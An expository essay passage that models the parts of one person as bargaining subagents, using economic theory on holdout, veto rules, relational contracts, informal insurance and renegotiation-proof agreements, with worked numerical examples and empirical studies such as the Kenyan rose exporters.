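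In *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, Holmstrom (1999) objects that Hart and Moore's model can explain why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Similarly, the model can suggest whether A or B should control the holidays, but not why control might belong to the person as a whole.

The parts of a person also find it hard to withhold anything from one another. In Hart and Moore's model, an investment benefits only groups that include the investor, as when a chef leaves and takes his skills with him. A cannot leave and take its knowledge of Portuguese with it. If B can use the language without A's consent, A may not get even the 3 it would receive from an even split.

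This difference also matters for vetoes. Hart and Moore prove that at most one party should have a veto over any asset, since every additional veto gives investors another person to bargain with. But they note that the result may fail if people invest in a physical asset instead of their own skills. Suppose two people build something together to sell. If only one of them owns it, the other gets none of the proceeds and has no reason to work on it. If both must approve the sale, they can split the money, so both have a reason to work. A skill that A has learned and B can use is more like this jointly built asset than like the chef's cuisine, so A may need a veto over the Lisbon job before it will learn Portuguese.

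## Holdout when every subagent has a veto

A veto over the Lisbon job would protect A's investment in Portuguese. But if several subagents have vetoes, each can refuse consent until it gets a larger share of the gains, which economists call *holdout*. Holdout needs at least three parties, because somebody must obtain more than one consent, whereas hold-up needs only two, one of whom exploits an investment that the other has made and cannot recover.

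*Holdups and Holdouts* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) illustrates both problems with *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.*, a 1970 New York case. Residents near a cement plant asked a court to close it because of its noise and dust. The plant had over $45 million in assets and employed 300 people, while the harm to the residents was about $185,000. The court let the plant stay open and ordered the company to pay damages.

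If the residents had won the right to close the plant, they could have demanded far more than $185,000, because the company had already built it. The company could have avoided this hold-up by buying their consent before it started building. But it would still have needed every resident to agree, and the last to do so could have demanded a large payment. Holdout therefore requires other remedies, such as bargaining with all the residents at once or a forced sale, which the court in effect imposed.

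### Five signatures, one at a time

Suppose a subagent wants to organize a plan worth 10 that needs the consent of five others. They lose nothing by consenting, but the plan is worthless with only four signatures. The organizer buys the signatures one by one and cannot recover what it has paid. At each step, the organizer and the next signer split evenly whatever the organizer still stands to gain.

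When the organizer reaches the fifth signer, it can't recover its earlier payments. The two therefore bargain over the full 10, and each gets 5. The fourth signer knows this, so it bargains over the 5 that the organizer expects to have left. The same reasoning applies to each earlier signer, back to the first.

| Signer | What the two bargain over | Payment to the signer | Left for the organizer |
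|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Fourth | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Third | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Second | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| First | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Every subagent wants to sign last. The organizer ends up with about 0.31, so if it must spend 0.5 to get started, it drops a plan that would have produced a net gain of 9.5.

The result is worse if signers lose something by consenting. Suppose each of the five loses 1. The plan is then worth doing if its value, *V*, is more than 5. But the organizer expects (*V* − 1)/2 after bargaining with the fifth signer, (*V* − 3)/4 after allowing for the fourth as well, and (*V* − 31)/32 after allowing for all five, so it will not begin unless *V* is at least 31.

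This is a special case of the land-purchase model in Miceli and Segerson's *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* (2011). Everyone in the model knows what each plot is worth to its owner and to the buyer, the buyer bargains with the owners in a fixed order, and bargaining takes no time. Holdout can therefore stop a good plan even among subagents that know one another's utilities.

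Laboratory evidence supports only part of this account. The danger to the plan seems better established than the advantage of signing last. *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-Assembly Problem* reports an experiment in which agreements that bound the buyer whether or not the other sellers agreed led to more delay and more failed deals. But where one seller earned more than the other under these agreements, it was the first, not the last.

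### Offers that depend on everyone signing

The organizer can instead offer payments that it owes only if all five sign. If talks with the fifth signer fail, the organizer loses nothing, so the fifth signer can no longer exploit the earlier payments. Each signer gets as much as the organizer keeps, so the six divide the 10 equally and receive 1.67 each. If consenting costs each signer 1, all six share the net gain of 5 equally, and the plan goes ahead whenever it is worth more than it costs.

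| Consents needed | Organizer's share with final payments | Organizer's share with conditional offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

Conditional offers do not prevent hold-up. If the organizer has to spend 2 before the talks begin, it will still abandon the plan, because it expects to get back only 1.67.

They also work only if something enforces the condition. Suppose the organizer pays four signers 1.67 each in advance, on a promise to return the money if the plan fails. If nothing enforces that promise, the fifth signer can again demand 5, and the organizer loses 1.67 overall. Paying everyone afterwards is no better, because the organizer has no reason to pay once the plan has succeeded. Firms could leave the money with a third party until everyone has signed. This may be harder for subagents, since a person cannot give back a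 free weekend they have already enjoyed.

John and David's pizza contract needs the same kind of condition, with neither waiver binding until both have signed. If David's waiver bound him before John had signed, John would expect 2.4 without signing but only 2.0 from the contract that benefits both, so he would have no reason to sign.

### Requiring less than unanimity

A group can also weaken holdouts by requiring fewer consents. The economists Buchanan and Tullock describe this as a trade-off between two costs in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. When more members have to agree, members suffer less often from decisions they opposed, and never do under unanimity. But agreement also becomes harder to reach, especially near unanimity. A rational member choosing a rule in advance would pick the one with the lowest total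 cost.

Suppose five subagents will vote on a proposal, and each is equally likely to gain from it or to lose 2, independently of the others. The expected losses in the table follow from these odds. The bargaining costs are invented, but they rise as Buchanan and Tullock expect.

| Votes required | Expected loss from being outvoted | Bargaining cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
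| 2 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best rule here requires four votes. The last step to unanimity makes agreement so much harder because every member becomes irreplaceable. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, gives the example of towns where a zoning change fails only if 20% of nearby property owners object. An owner who turns down compensation may find too few allies to block the change, so holding out for more is risky.

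Buchanan and Tullock think that rational parties will eventually reach an efficient agreement even under unanimity, because until they do, they can all still gain from one. But the parties lose time and effort bargaining. Miceli and Segerson's buyer may never start, because it risks losing its earlier payments if a later seller refuses.

*The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) points out that the best rule can be at either extreme, unanimity or private choice, and that there may be more than one optimal majority. Buchanan and Tullock themselves expect people to insist on something close to unanimity when a decision could take away property they already have. The collector has the same reason to keep a veto over giving up the egg.

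### The liberum veto

In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a unanimity rule often kept parliament from passing laws. From the mid-seventeenth century until the late eighteenth, any member of the parliament, the Sejm, could end the session and cancel all the laws it had passed. Each deputy therefore had the same power as a last signer until the session closed. Historians usually credit Władysław Siciński with the first use of this *liberum veto*, in 1652. Of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, roughly a third passed no laws, mostly because of a veto. Under Augustus III, whose reign ended in 1763, only one session passed any.

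Russia and Prussia sometimes bribed deputies to block reforms. A deputy who took such a bribe wanted the session to fail, not a larger share of its benefits. Unanimity therefore has a weakness besides holdout, because an outsider can block a decision by buying only the cheapest veto.

Abolishing the veto was difficult because any deputy could veto the attempt. The Commonwealth avoided this problem by using an older institution, the confederation, which allowed the Sejm to decide by majority. The Sejm of 1788–1792 met as a confederation and adopted the constitution of 3 May 1791, which abolished the liberum veto. A committee of subagents would likewise need another accepted procedure to remove a veto against its holder's wishes.

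### What a veto committee loses under majority rule

When a committee has only two members, such as the collector and the sentimental member, the only alternative to unanimity is to let one of them act alone. If either may do so, the sentimental member will swap the egg for the album and the collector will swap it back. They can keep losing money indefinitely if each swap costs a cent.

Larger committees can use majority rule, but it may make their preferences circular. Suppose three members rank three pizzas as follows.

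| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| 2 | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
| 3 | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom |

Two of the three prefer pepperoni to mushroom, two prefer mushroom to anchovy, and two prefer anchovy to pepperoni. A trader could keep offering the committee the topping that a majority prefers to its current one and collect a fee for each swap, which was impossible while every member had a veto.

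Requiring a larger majority reduces the danger. If four of five members must approve each swap, a cycle of *m* swaps needs at least 4*m* votes in favour. No member can favour every swap in a cycle, so the five members can cast at most 5(*m* − 1) such votes. A cycle is therefore possible only with five or more options. A committee that rarely faces that many options could use this rule to weaken its holdouts with little risk of a cycle, although it would sometimes overrule a member.

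### Whether everyone eventually signs

So far, the group has had only one plan to accept or reject. But some subagents might make a smaller deal first and use it to improve their position. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) studies this possibility with a model in which players repeatedly make and end binding agreements. Its main example is countries that link their carbon markets. The *grand coalition*, an agreement that covers everyone, always produces the highest total payoff.

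Groups that already have agreements can form a larger one only if everyone it covers consents. Ending an agreement also ends any larger agreement built on it. Heitzig considers one rule that lets any member end an agreement alone, and another that requires the consent of everyone in the largest agreement that would end. When players sign an agreement, they divide the gain over what they would have received without it, and each gets a positive share.

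Once the grand coalition forms, it lasts under either rule, however patient the players are. If ending it requires everyone's consent, they would all have to expect to do better outside it, which is impossible because the total is highest inside. If one player can end it alone, anyone who would gain by breaking up a smaller agreement inside it could have done so before it formed, and would have preferred that to signing. The model does not cover a player who leaves while the others continue to cooperate.

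It is harder to show that the grand coalition will form at all. In Heitzig's four-player example, each player gets an equal share of any gain from the full agreement. Each row of the table lists the payoffs of players 1 to 4 in order.

| Agreements in force | Current payoffs | Payoffs if all four sign now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 112, 128 | 4, 4, 116, 132 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 120, 120, 0, 0 | 124, 124, 4, 4 |
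| Both pairs | 0, 0, 120, 120 | 4, 4, 124, 124 |
| Players 3 and 4 | 0, 0, −8, 8 | 64, 64, 56, 72 |

Signing would immediately benefit everyone in every row, but it would make the current division permanent. With no agreements in force, players 1 and 2 would get only 4 each, so they form a pair first. Players 3 and 4 then refuse to sign for 4 each and form a pair of their own. Players 1 and 2 dissolve their pair, players 3 and 4 do the same, and the cycle starts again.

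Heitzig found this cycle in an earlier version of the model. It does not persist in the current version, where any player can propose to leave things as they are. No player's prospects can improve at every step of a cycle, so at some step each player would rather stay put, and in the model that preference has some chance of prevailing. A cycle could continue only if its steps were partly random. Heitzig has neither found such a cycle nor ruled one out, so it is unknown whether the grand coalition can fail to form.

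He does prove that the grand coalition forms in several cases. Three players always form it, except possibly when a player is exactly indifferent. Very impatient players also form it if every agreement benefits its signatories. It also forms if every player prefers any version of it to any smaller arrangement and ending an agreement takes unanimous consent. When one player can end an agreement alone, this last proof fails, because players may refuse to sign if they expect someone to dissolve the grand coalition straight away. The exit rule therefore matters mainly before everyone has signed.

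The more patient players are, the less they lose by holding out. Suppose the group loses 16 in each period without a full agreement. If players value the next period half as much as the current one, waiting one more period reduces the group's payoff by 8 on Heitzig's scale. If they value it 99% as much, waiting reduces the payoff by only 0.16.

The rule for sharing gains matters more. In the results so far, players share the change in their current payoffs. If they instead share the change in their expected long-run payoffs, and every agreement benefits its signatories as a group in the long run, nobody gains by ending an agreement. The grand coalition then forms in at most *n* − 1 steps for *n* players, whichever exit rule applies, so five subagents would need at most four steps.

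This is encouraging for small veto committees. In Heitzig's model, the full agreement binds nobody until everyone has signed, so it works like a conditional offer. Three subagents that share gains in this way should reach it. But he assumes that players can compensate one another without limit, and says that much of the case for reaching full agreement fails without this assumption. The collector and the sentimental member may have nothing to trade except the egg and the album. The model also assumes that members comply with an agreement while it remains in force.

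## Repeated interaction as a substitute for an enforcer

Like Heitzig's players, subagents without an enforcer may still keep an agreement if breaking it would mean losing future cooperation. An informal agreement that rests on the value of the continuing relationship is called a *relational contract*. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) find such agreements throughout business, within and between firms. Informal agreements covered important gaps even in the 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers union.

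A relational contract can depend on facts that no court could check, because only the parties have to observe them. If A notices that B tried only half-heartedly to get the Lisbon job, A can stop cooperating without having to prove it to anyone.

### Exchanging favours without a last round

Suppose A and B now take turns doing each other favours indefinitely, instead of exchanging them just once. In each round, one of them can give up 1 unit of utility to give the other 3, and any refusal ends the exchange for good.

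How much the later rounds matter depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is the present value of one unit of utility in the next round. It is below 1 if a subagent is impatient or if the exchange might stop. With a δ of 0.5, a favour worth 3 in the next round is worth 1.5 now.

A subagent whose turn it is to pay loses 1 now, gains 3 in the next round, loses 1 in the round after that, and so on. The total value of paying is

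−1 + 3δ − δ² + 3δ³ − … = (3δ − 1) / (1 − δ²).

Refusing is worth 0, so paying is at least as good as refusing if δ is at least 1/3. More generally, if a favour costs *c* and is worth *b* to the other side, δ must be at least *c*/*b*.

| Discount factor | Value to the payer of continuing the exchange | Does the payer keep the deal? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | No |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | Just |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | Yes |
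| 0.9 | 9.95 | Yes |

The middle column also shows the largest loss a subagent would accept on a single occasion to keep the exchange going. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would do one unusually demanding favour at a loss of 1.5, but not at a loss of 2.

Delay makes the deal harder to keep. If A does two favours in a row before B does two in return, the discount factor must be at least 0.58 instead of 0.33. The part of a person that wants leisure therefore needs more patience if it gives up weekend after weekend for a distant holiday than if it gets its time back the following week.

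Repetition can also reduce the need for outside enforcement. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, observes that almost all contracts combine outside enforcement with self-enforcement. In a single exchange, only a fine above 1 would make B pay. With a discount factor of 0.25, the future exchange is worth 0.73 to B, so a fine of 0.27 is enough.

All this assumes that a refusal permanently ends the exchange. The threat is weaker if A and B would later agree to forgive the refusal and start again.

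### Temptation and the value of the relationship

The same comparison applies to any self-enforcing agreement. Under the rule in Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), a party stops cooperating if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing.

Baker and colleagues combine the conditions for two parties into one. Let *T* be the most that the two together could be tempted to gain by breaking the deal, *S* their joint surplus per round under the deal, and *F* their joint surplus per round under the best alternative if it collapses. The deal can hold if

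*T* ≤ (*S* − *F*) × δ / (1 − δ).

Only the totals matter because the parties can adjust a regular payment between them, giving more of the future surplus to whichever side is more tempted to leave. Subagents may have no way to make such a payment. Suppose each favour A does takes 1 from A and gives B 5, while each favour B does takes 1 from B and gives A only 1. A will never give up 1 now to get 1 later, even though the exchange is very valuable to the pair. If B can also transfer 1 to A each round, the deal holds with a discount factor of 0.5.

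A good alternative can make a better deal unsustainable. In the original exchange, A and B each gain 1 per round on average. Suppose that after a refusal each could get 0.9 per round elsewhere, starting with the next round. The exchange is still better, but the discount factor it requires rises from 1/3 to 2/3. Baker and colleagues find the same effect inside firms. A company that brings work in-house may be unable to improve on a mediocre market arrangement, because an employee or manager who breaks a promise can always fall back on the market.

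Ownership also changes the temptation to break a promise. Suppose a supplier makes parts worth 10 each to a buyer if good and 6 if poor. Either kind would sell for 4 elsewhere. The two agree that the supplier should earn 5 more for a good part than for a poor one. If the buyer owns the parts, he can promise to pay 5 for a good one and nothing for a poor one, but he can also keep a good part without paying the 5.

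If the supplier owns them, they can agree on prices of 9 and 4. Without the agreement, they would bargain to prices of 7 and 5, halfway between a part's value to the buyer and its value elsewhere. The buyer can save only 2 by breaking his word, and the supplier can gain only 1, so the total temptation is 3 instead of 5. But if the outside price swings between 0 and 5, the total rises to 5.5, and ownership by the buyer becomes safer.

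A's control over the holidays could therefore make cooperation either easier or harder to sustain. A can withhold holidays if B breaks a promise, but A also has less to lose if B stops cooperating.

### Roses sold without enforceable contracts

In *The Value of Relationships*, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015) tested the theory on Kenyan firms that export roses. A foreign buyer can refuse to pay by claiming that the roses arrived in bad condition, and the exporter can claim that they did not. Exporters can also sell at the Dutch flower auctions, where prices rise sharply around Valentine's Day, while prices in direct relationships stay fairly steady. Macchiavello and Morjaria used customs records from 2004 to 2008 to identify 189 direct relationships between 56 exporters and 71 buyers, each with at least 20 shipments in a 20-week period.

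The auctions make it possible to measure the temptation to break an agreement. Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay 6 for a box of roses that would fetch 10 at auction. The exporter could gain 4 by selling the box there, and the buyer could gain 6 by taking it and not paying. These gains add up to the auction price of 10, and would do so whatever price they had agreed on. If both keep their word out of self-interest, the relationship must be worth at least the auction value of the roses they trade in the week when that value is highest. On average, this minimum was 3.84 times the relationship's weekly revenue.

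But honest partners would also resist temptation, so the figure does not show that partners keep their word because they value the future relationship. Macchiavello and Morjaria therefore looked at unexpected changes in auction prices. If the value of the relationship limits how much the partners can safely trade, a 1% rise in the auction price should reduce the volume by 1%, leaving the temptation unchanged. Partners who would keep their word anyway have no such reason to trade less. The estimated reduction was 0.94%, close to the prediction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.7%, so the test can't exclude a much weaker response. Relationships were no more likely to end in weeks when auction prices were high.

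The simplest theory does less well at explaining why older relationships are worth more. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) and Levin (2003) showed that the best relational contract can stay the same from one period to the next, so a relationship's value should not depend on its age. But in the Kenyan data, relationships with 10% more past shipments were worth about 6% more. Macchiavello and Morjaria suggest that buyers gradually learn which exporters are reliable. If half of all exporters always deliver and the rest fail 20% of the time, a buyer's confidence that a new exporter is reliable rises from 50% to 75% after five successful deliveries and to 90% after ten.

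Ethnic violence after the election of December 2007 provided a further test. Exporters in the affected regions were missing half their workers on average and could not supply all their buyers. They delivered most reliably to buyers they had dealt with for an intermediate length of time. That fits the learning explanation, since a new relationship is worth little and an exporter in an old one has already proved itself.

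Subagents that know one another's utilities may still doubt whether the others can do what they promise. B may intend to keep a week free for A but fail when a deadline arrives. A may then risk only small favours until B has kept a few promises.

### Many agreements that could hold

A and B can exchange favours unequally. Suppose A always does a favour on its turn, while a random draw that both can see determines whether B must do one on its turn. Refusing a favour that is due still ends the exchange. The table shows undiscounted gains over two rounds, with one turn for each agent.

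| How often B has to pay | A's average gain | B's average gain | Discount factor required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 80% of the time | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.42 |
| 60% of the time | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.56 |
| 40% of the time | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.83 |

If both have a discount factor of 0.9, all of these arrangements are self-enforcing, and so are their mirror images in favour of A. A will accept even the arrangement that is worst for it because the only alternative is no exchange. Never cooperating is also stable, since neither gains by doing a favour that the other will not return.

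The *folk theorem* generalizes this result. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, repeated play can sustain any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to. Here that minimum is 0, because A and B can always refuse to pay.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible without an enforcer, but not that it will happen or on what terms. Requiring efficiency does not narrow the choice much, because every arrangement in the table is on the Pareto frontier. Patience makes promises easier to enforce, including those in lopsided deals. A and B therefore face the same bargaining problem as John and David, who could both gain from many different pizza contracts. Repetition alone does not determine which arrangement A and B choose, but their expectations, past dealings or designer may.

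### Insurance between parties that can leave

Subagents can also insure each other. Suppose A and B have ten free hours between them each week, and control of those hours is divided at random. In a third of weeks A controls eight hours and B two, in another third B controls eight and A two, and in the rest they control five each. Each one's utility is the square root of the hours it ends up with, so an extra hour matters more to whoever has fewer.

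An even split every week would make both subagents better off on average. But a subagent that controls eight hours has to give up three now in return for extra hours in later weeks when it controls fewer. If it refuses, from then on each subagent keeps whatever hours it controls. It will accept the even split only if its discount factor is at least about 0.89.

With a discount factor of 0.85, A and B can still partially insure each other. The best self-enforcing arrangement gives the lucky subagent about 5.6 hours, just enough to keep it from leaving. It then keeps this larger share until the other subagent is lucky. If they begin with equal shares, six weeks might go as follows.

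| Week | Hours A controls | Hours A gets | Weight on A's utility | Weight on B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.6 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.4 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 8 | 5.6 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Each week, the composite agent divides the hours as if it maximized a weighted sum of the two utilities. The weights change whenever one subagent would otherwise leave. In weeks 1, 3 and 5, A and B control the same number of hours but divide them differently each time, because the division depends on which subagent was last tempted to leave.

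*Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies*, by Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, shows that the efficient arrangement between two households that cannot store anything follows a simple updating rule. Each household's weight stays the same if both would remain in the arrangement. Otherwise, the weights change by just enough to keep the tempted household from leaving.

The weights eventually settle only if the parties are patient enough. *Implications of efficient risk sharing without commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) shows that sufficiently patient parties will share risk fully in the long run, while less patient ones never will. An earlier paper, *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing Without Commitment*, states the condition more exactly. If any fully efficient division is self-enforcing, every efficient arrangement eventually leads to one, and the lack of commitment stops mattering. A sufficiently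 patient pair therefore ends up with fixed weights, like the single maximizer that Wentworth and Lorell expect.

The power to break a promise can bring lasting advantages. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray 2002) studies a relationship in which one party can commit to the current agreement and the other can renege on it. After a finite number of periods, every efficient sequence of agreements gives the party that can renege the best terms it could get under any efficient sequence. The prospect of these terms keeps it from reneging until then. By this logic, a subagent that can bind itself may gradually lose influence to one that cannot.

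Evidence for shifting weights comes from villages where households help each other through bad years. If households pooled all their risks, each one's consumption would depend on the village's total income, not on the household's own. Earlier research had found that consumption does depend on the household's own income. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) used data from three Indian villages to test whether the freedom to leave could explain this. The model fully accounted for how consumption responds to income over time but failed to explain how consumption is distributed across households.

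The result supports the idea that weights move when a party is tempted to leave. It is weaker evidence about where the weights come from, which the folk theorem also leaves open. Similar patterns might arise for other reasons, for instance if households could hide their income. But Kocherlakota argues that past events affect consumption differently when commitment is the problem, so researchers can in principle use the data to distinguish the two explanations.

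### What weakens repetition inside an agent

An exchange of favours fails if everyone knows when it will end. If A and B know that round 100 is the last, whoever owes the favour in that round will get nothing back and so refuses. Whoever owes the favour in round 99 then has nothing to gain either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. An uncertain ending does much less harm. If A and B are otherwise perfectly patient, their deal can last even when each round has a two-thirds chance of being the final one, because their discount factor is still 1/3. Baker and colleagues therefore assume that their parties either live forever or end together at a random date.

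Many of a person's goals have a foreseeable end. A subagent that wants to finish a degree gains nothing from favours after the person graduates, so other subagents have reason to distrust its promises in the final year, and perhaps long before. A subagent that wants leisure is a more reliable partner, because that want returns every week.

The exchange can also end if outside pressure may eliminate A, because both subagents then have to discount the future more heavily. If their original discount factor is 0.5, a chance above one third that A will disappear before the next round is enough to end it.

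The problem is worse if B can remove A and take what A used to provide. Suppose B could then use A's free weekends without asking and still get 3 every other round. B would keep all the benefits of the exchange without giving anything in return, so it would prefer to remove A no matter how patient it was. Repetition protects A only if B needs A's willing cooperation. For example, when a person gives up a hobby to work longer hours, the part of them that valued the hobby may have no way to retaliate.

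Shifts in power that leave A in place can have the same effect. If A's alternatives improve a little, B can give it a larger share, as in the insurance example, but this works only while both still gain enough from the relationship. If both know that from round 50 onward B will be able to get everything it wants without A, they also know that B will stop giving A its share then. Round 50 becomes a known last round, and the exchange unravels backward from there.

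Repetition also depends on detecting breaches. If A detects a breach with probability *d*, B saves 1 by defaulting but loses the future exchange only with that probability. With a discount factor of 0.5, that future exchange is worth 1.67 to B, so A must detect at least 60% of breaches to deter default. With a discount factor of 0.9, about 10% is enough.

False alarms do damage too, because each one ends a deal that both subagents were keeping. A shared memory should make outright breaches easy to detect, but B can still describe every cancelled holiday as an emergency. This makes it hard for A to tell a broken promise from bad luck, unless the person has adopted a rule, such as never working on Sundays, that makes any exception obvious.

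## Deals that the parties would later agree to rewrite

A's threat to stop exchanging favours permanently deters B from refusing one only if B expects A to carry it out. Once B has refused, however, both would gain by forgetting the refusal and starting again. A deal can therefore fail either because one party breaks it against the other's wishes or because all the parties agree to replace it. An enforcer that responds to complaints, as a court does, can prevent the first kind of failure but not the second, because nobody complains about a change that everyone agreed to.

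John and David's pizza contract fails only in the first way. After the draw, whoever has to waive his veto would rather use it, but no change to the contract suits both men. If only David has to waive his veto, he would like to cancel the contract, but John gains from it and refuses. If both have to waive, John would prefer that only David did, but David would then lose. An enforcer therefore only has to protect one man from the other.

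### A threat that both would drop

In the exchange of favours, suppose the discount factor is 0.5, B has just refused, and it is A's turn. If A does B a favour and the exchange resumes, the exchange is worth 0.67 to A and 3.33 to B. If the exchange ends, both get nothing, so B can propose a fresh start and A will accept. But if B expects this, it saves 1 by refusing and loses nothing, so it refuses every time. A foresees this and never does B a favour.

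Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, raise this objection to many of the threats economists use to explain cooperation. Players who think cooperation can last are unlikely to abandon it permanently because one of them cheated once.

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) gives an example of what players can lose by talking. Two players meet twice, and each time they can coordinate on an outcome worth 4, 3 or 1 to each. Only the outcome worth 4 tempts a player to cheat, because the cheat gets 5. If the players can talk only before the first meeting, they can agree to aim for 4 and then 3, and to punish any cheating by settling for 1 at the second meeting. Neither player cheats, because cheating would gain 1 at the first meeting and lose 2 at the second.

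If they can talk again before the second meeting, they will choose 3 whatever happened at the first. Cheating at the first meeting then goes unpunished, so they can do no better than 3 at both meetings, and each gets a total of 6 instead of 7.

### A punishment that pays the punisher

A and B can save their exchange by choosing a milder punishment. If B refuses a favour, A withholds its next one. B then has to do a favour first, and the exchange continues as before. The same rule applies if A refuses.

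If B refuses, it saves 1 now and loses 3 in the next round, so B cooperates if 3δ is at least 1. The discount factor δ must therefore be at least 1/3, the same as under the permanent threat. If B refuses again when it should restart the exchange, A withholds another favour, and B faces the same choice.

A has no reason to forgive B. B will do its favour in the next round anyway, so A saves 1 by withholding its own. B has nothing to offer in return for forgiveness, because it is already going to do a favour every time its turn comes. The table shows the value of each situation when it is A's turn and the discount factor is 0.5.

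| Situation | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A pays as usual | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| A withholds one favour because B refused | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| The exchange has ended for good | 0 | 0 |

Farrell and Maskin call a plan *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it meets two conditions. No player can ever gain by departing from it alone, and it never leads to a situation that every player likes less than some other situation it could lead to. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently proposed the same test in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*. The milder punishment passes the test because A prefers the second row of the table and B prefers the first. The permanent threat fails because both prefer the first row to the last.

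The same method works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After a betrayal, the offender has to cooperate while the other player betrays, which gives the punisher 3 instead of the usual 2. Farrell and Maskin report a result by the economist Eric van Damme that players need no more patience to sustain cooperation this way than with a threat of permanent punishment. They add that in most games, the chance to renegotiate makes cooperation harder.

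Keeping the deal would also be harder for A and B if they could compensate each other. The favour that A withholds would take 1 unit of utility from A and give B 3, so both would gain if B gave A 2 units in return for it, for example. B would then lose only 2 units in the next round by refusing, and the discount factor would have to be at least 1/2. Payments between subagents can make a bargain easier to reach, but they can also let an offender avoid punishment by compensating the punisher.

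Weak renegotiation-proofness does not guarantee a good outcome. A plan in which A and B never do each other any favours also passes the test, because their situation never changes. The strong version requires that no other weakly renegotiation-proof plan would be better for everyone at any point. The milder punishment passes this test too, because in every situation it leads to, at least one subagent will do all its remaining favours, so neither can gain without the other losing. In some games, no plan passes the strong test. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, note that researchers largely accept the weak version as a minimum but disagree about how to strengthen it.

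### When the punisher has nothing to gain

In some relationships, there is no punishment that the punisher would want to carry out. Farrell and Maskin's example is a version of stone, paper, scissors in which a win is worth 1 and a loss or tie is worth nothing. Two players who choose at random average 1/3 each, but they could average 1/2 by taking turns to win.

If one party breaks the agreement to take turns, the other can try to punish the offender by choosing less helpfully. But whatever the punisher does, the offender's best reply earns at least as much as the punisher can earn. Any punishment that holds the offender below 1/2 therefore also leaves the punisher below 1/2, and both would rather return to taking turns. The only weakly renegotiation-proof result gives each party 1/3.

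Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that in almost every two-player game with finitely many options, sufficiently patient players have an efficient plan that is weakly renegotiation-proof. Renegotiation may still limit the terms of that plan. For two firms that compete on price, Farrell and Maskin find that each must get nearly a third of the joint profit for full collusion to survive renegotiation, whereas without renegotiation patient firms could sustain almost any split. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a mistake in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general conditions and corrected it by making the conditions slightly stricter.

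Kivinen and Kuzmics study a relationship in which one party has the information and the other makes the decisions, which may be closer to the relationship between subagents. Their main example is a politician who depends on a single official for advice. The politician could threaten to ignore the official permanently after one lie. Carrying out the threat would hurt them both, so they would agree to drop it.

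A politician who always gets the best possible outcome cannot gain by punishing the official, so every credible arrangement leaves the politician clearly short of that outcome. For instance, the official might always tell the truth while the politician acts partly in the official's interest. Similarly, if only A knows how tired the person is, B may have to allow some rest it considers unnecessary so that A reports honestly.

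Easy communication between subagents undermines threats that would hurt everyone if carried out, but not threats that reward whoever carries them out. Firms can end talks by sending their negotiators home, but subagents inside one person may be unable to stop dealing with one another.

Some theorists doubt that renegotiation does so much damage. Farrell and Maskin describe a proposal by the economist Peter de Marzo in which any player can insist at any time on returning to the original plan, which in effect lets each player veto forgiveness. Sufficiently patient players can then sustain any efficient outcome that the folk theorem allows. The proposal helps subagents only if the original plan keeps its authority after they have all agreed to set it aside.

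With three or more subagents, a plan also has to survive deals between some of them. If B and C can gain by calling off a punishment between themselves, A's objection would not stop them. Farrell and Maskin therefore doubt that their definitions suit more than two players.

### Terms that are useful only in advance

Renegotiation can also ruin an ordinary contract, even when neither party threatens to end the relationship. Suppose B wants A to study for an exam but cannot tell how hard A tries. Studying lowers A's utility by 0.8 and raises the chance of passing from 40% to 80%. A's utility from free time is the square root of the number of hours. B promises A nine hours if the person passes and one hour if not.

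| | A studies | A does not study |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility from free time | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Cost of studying | 0.8 | 0 |
| Net expected utility | 1.8 | 1.8 |

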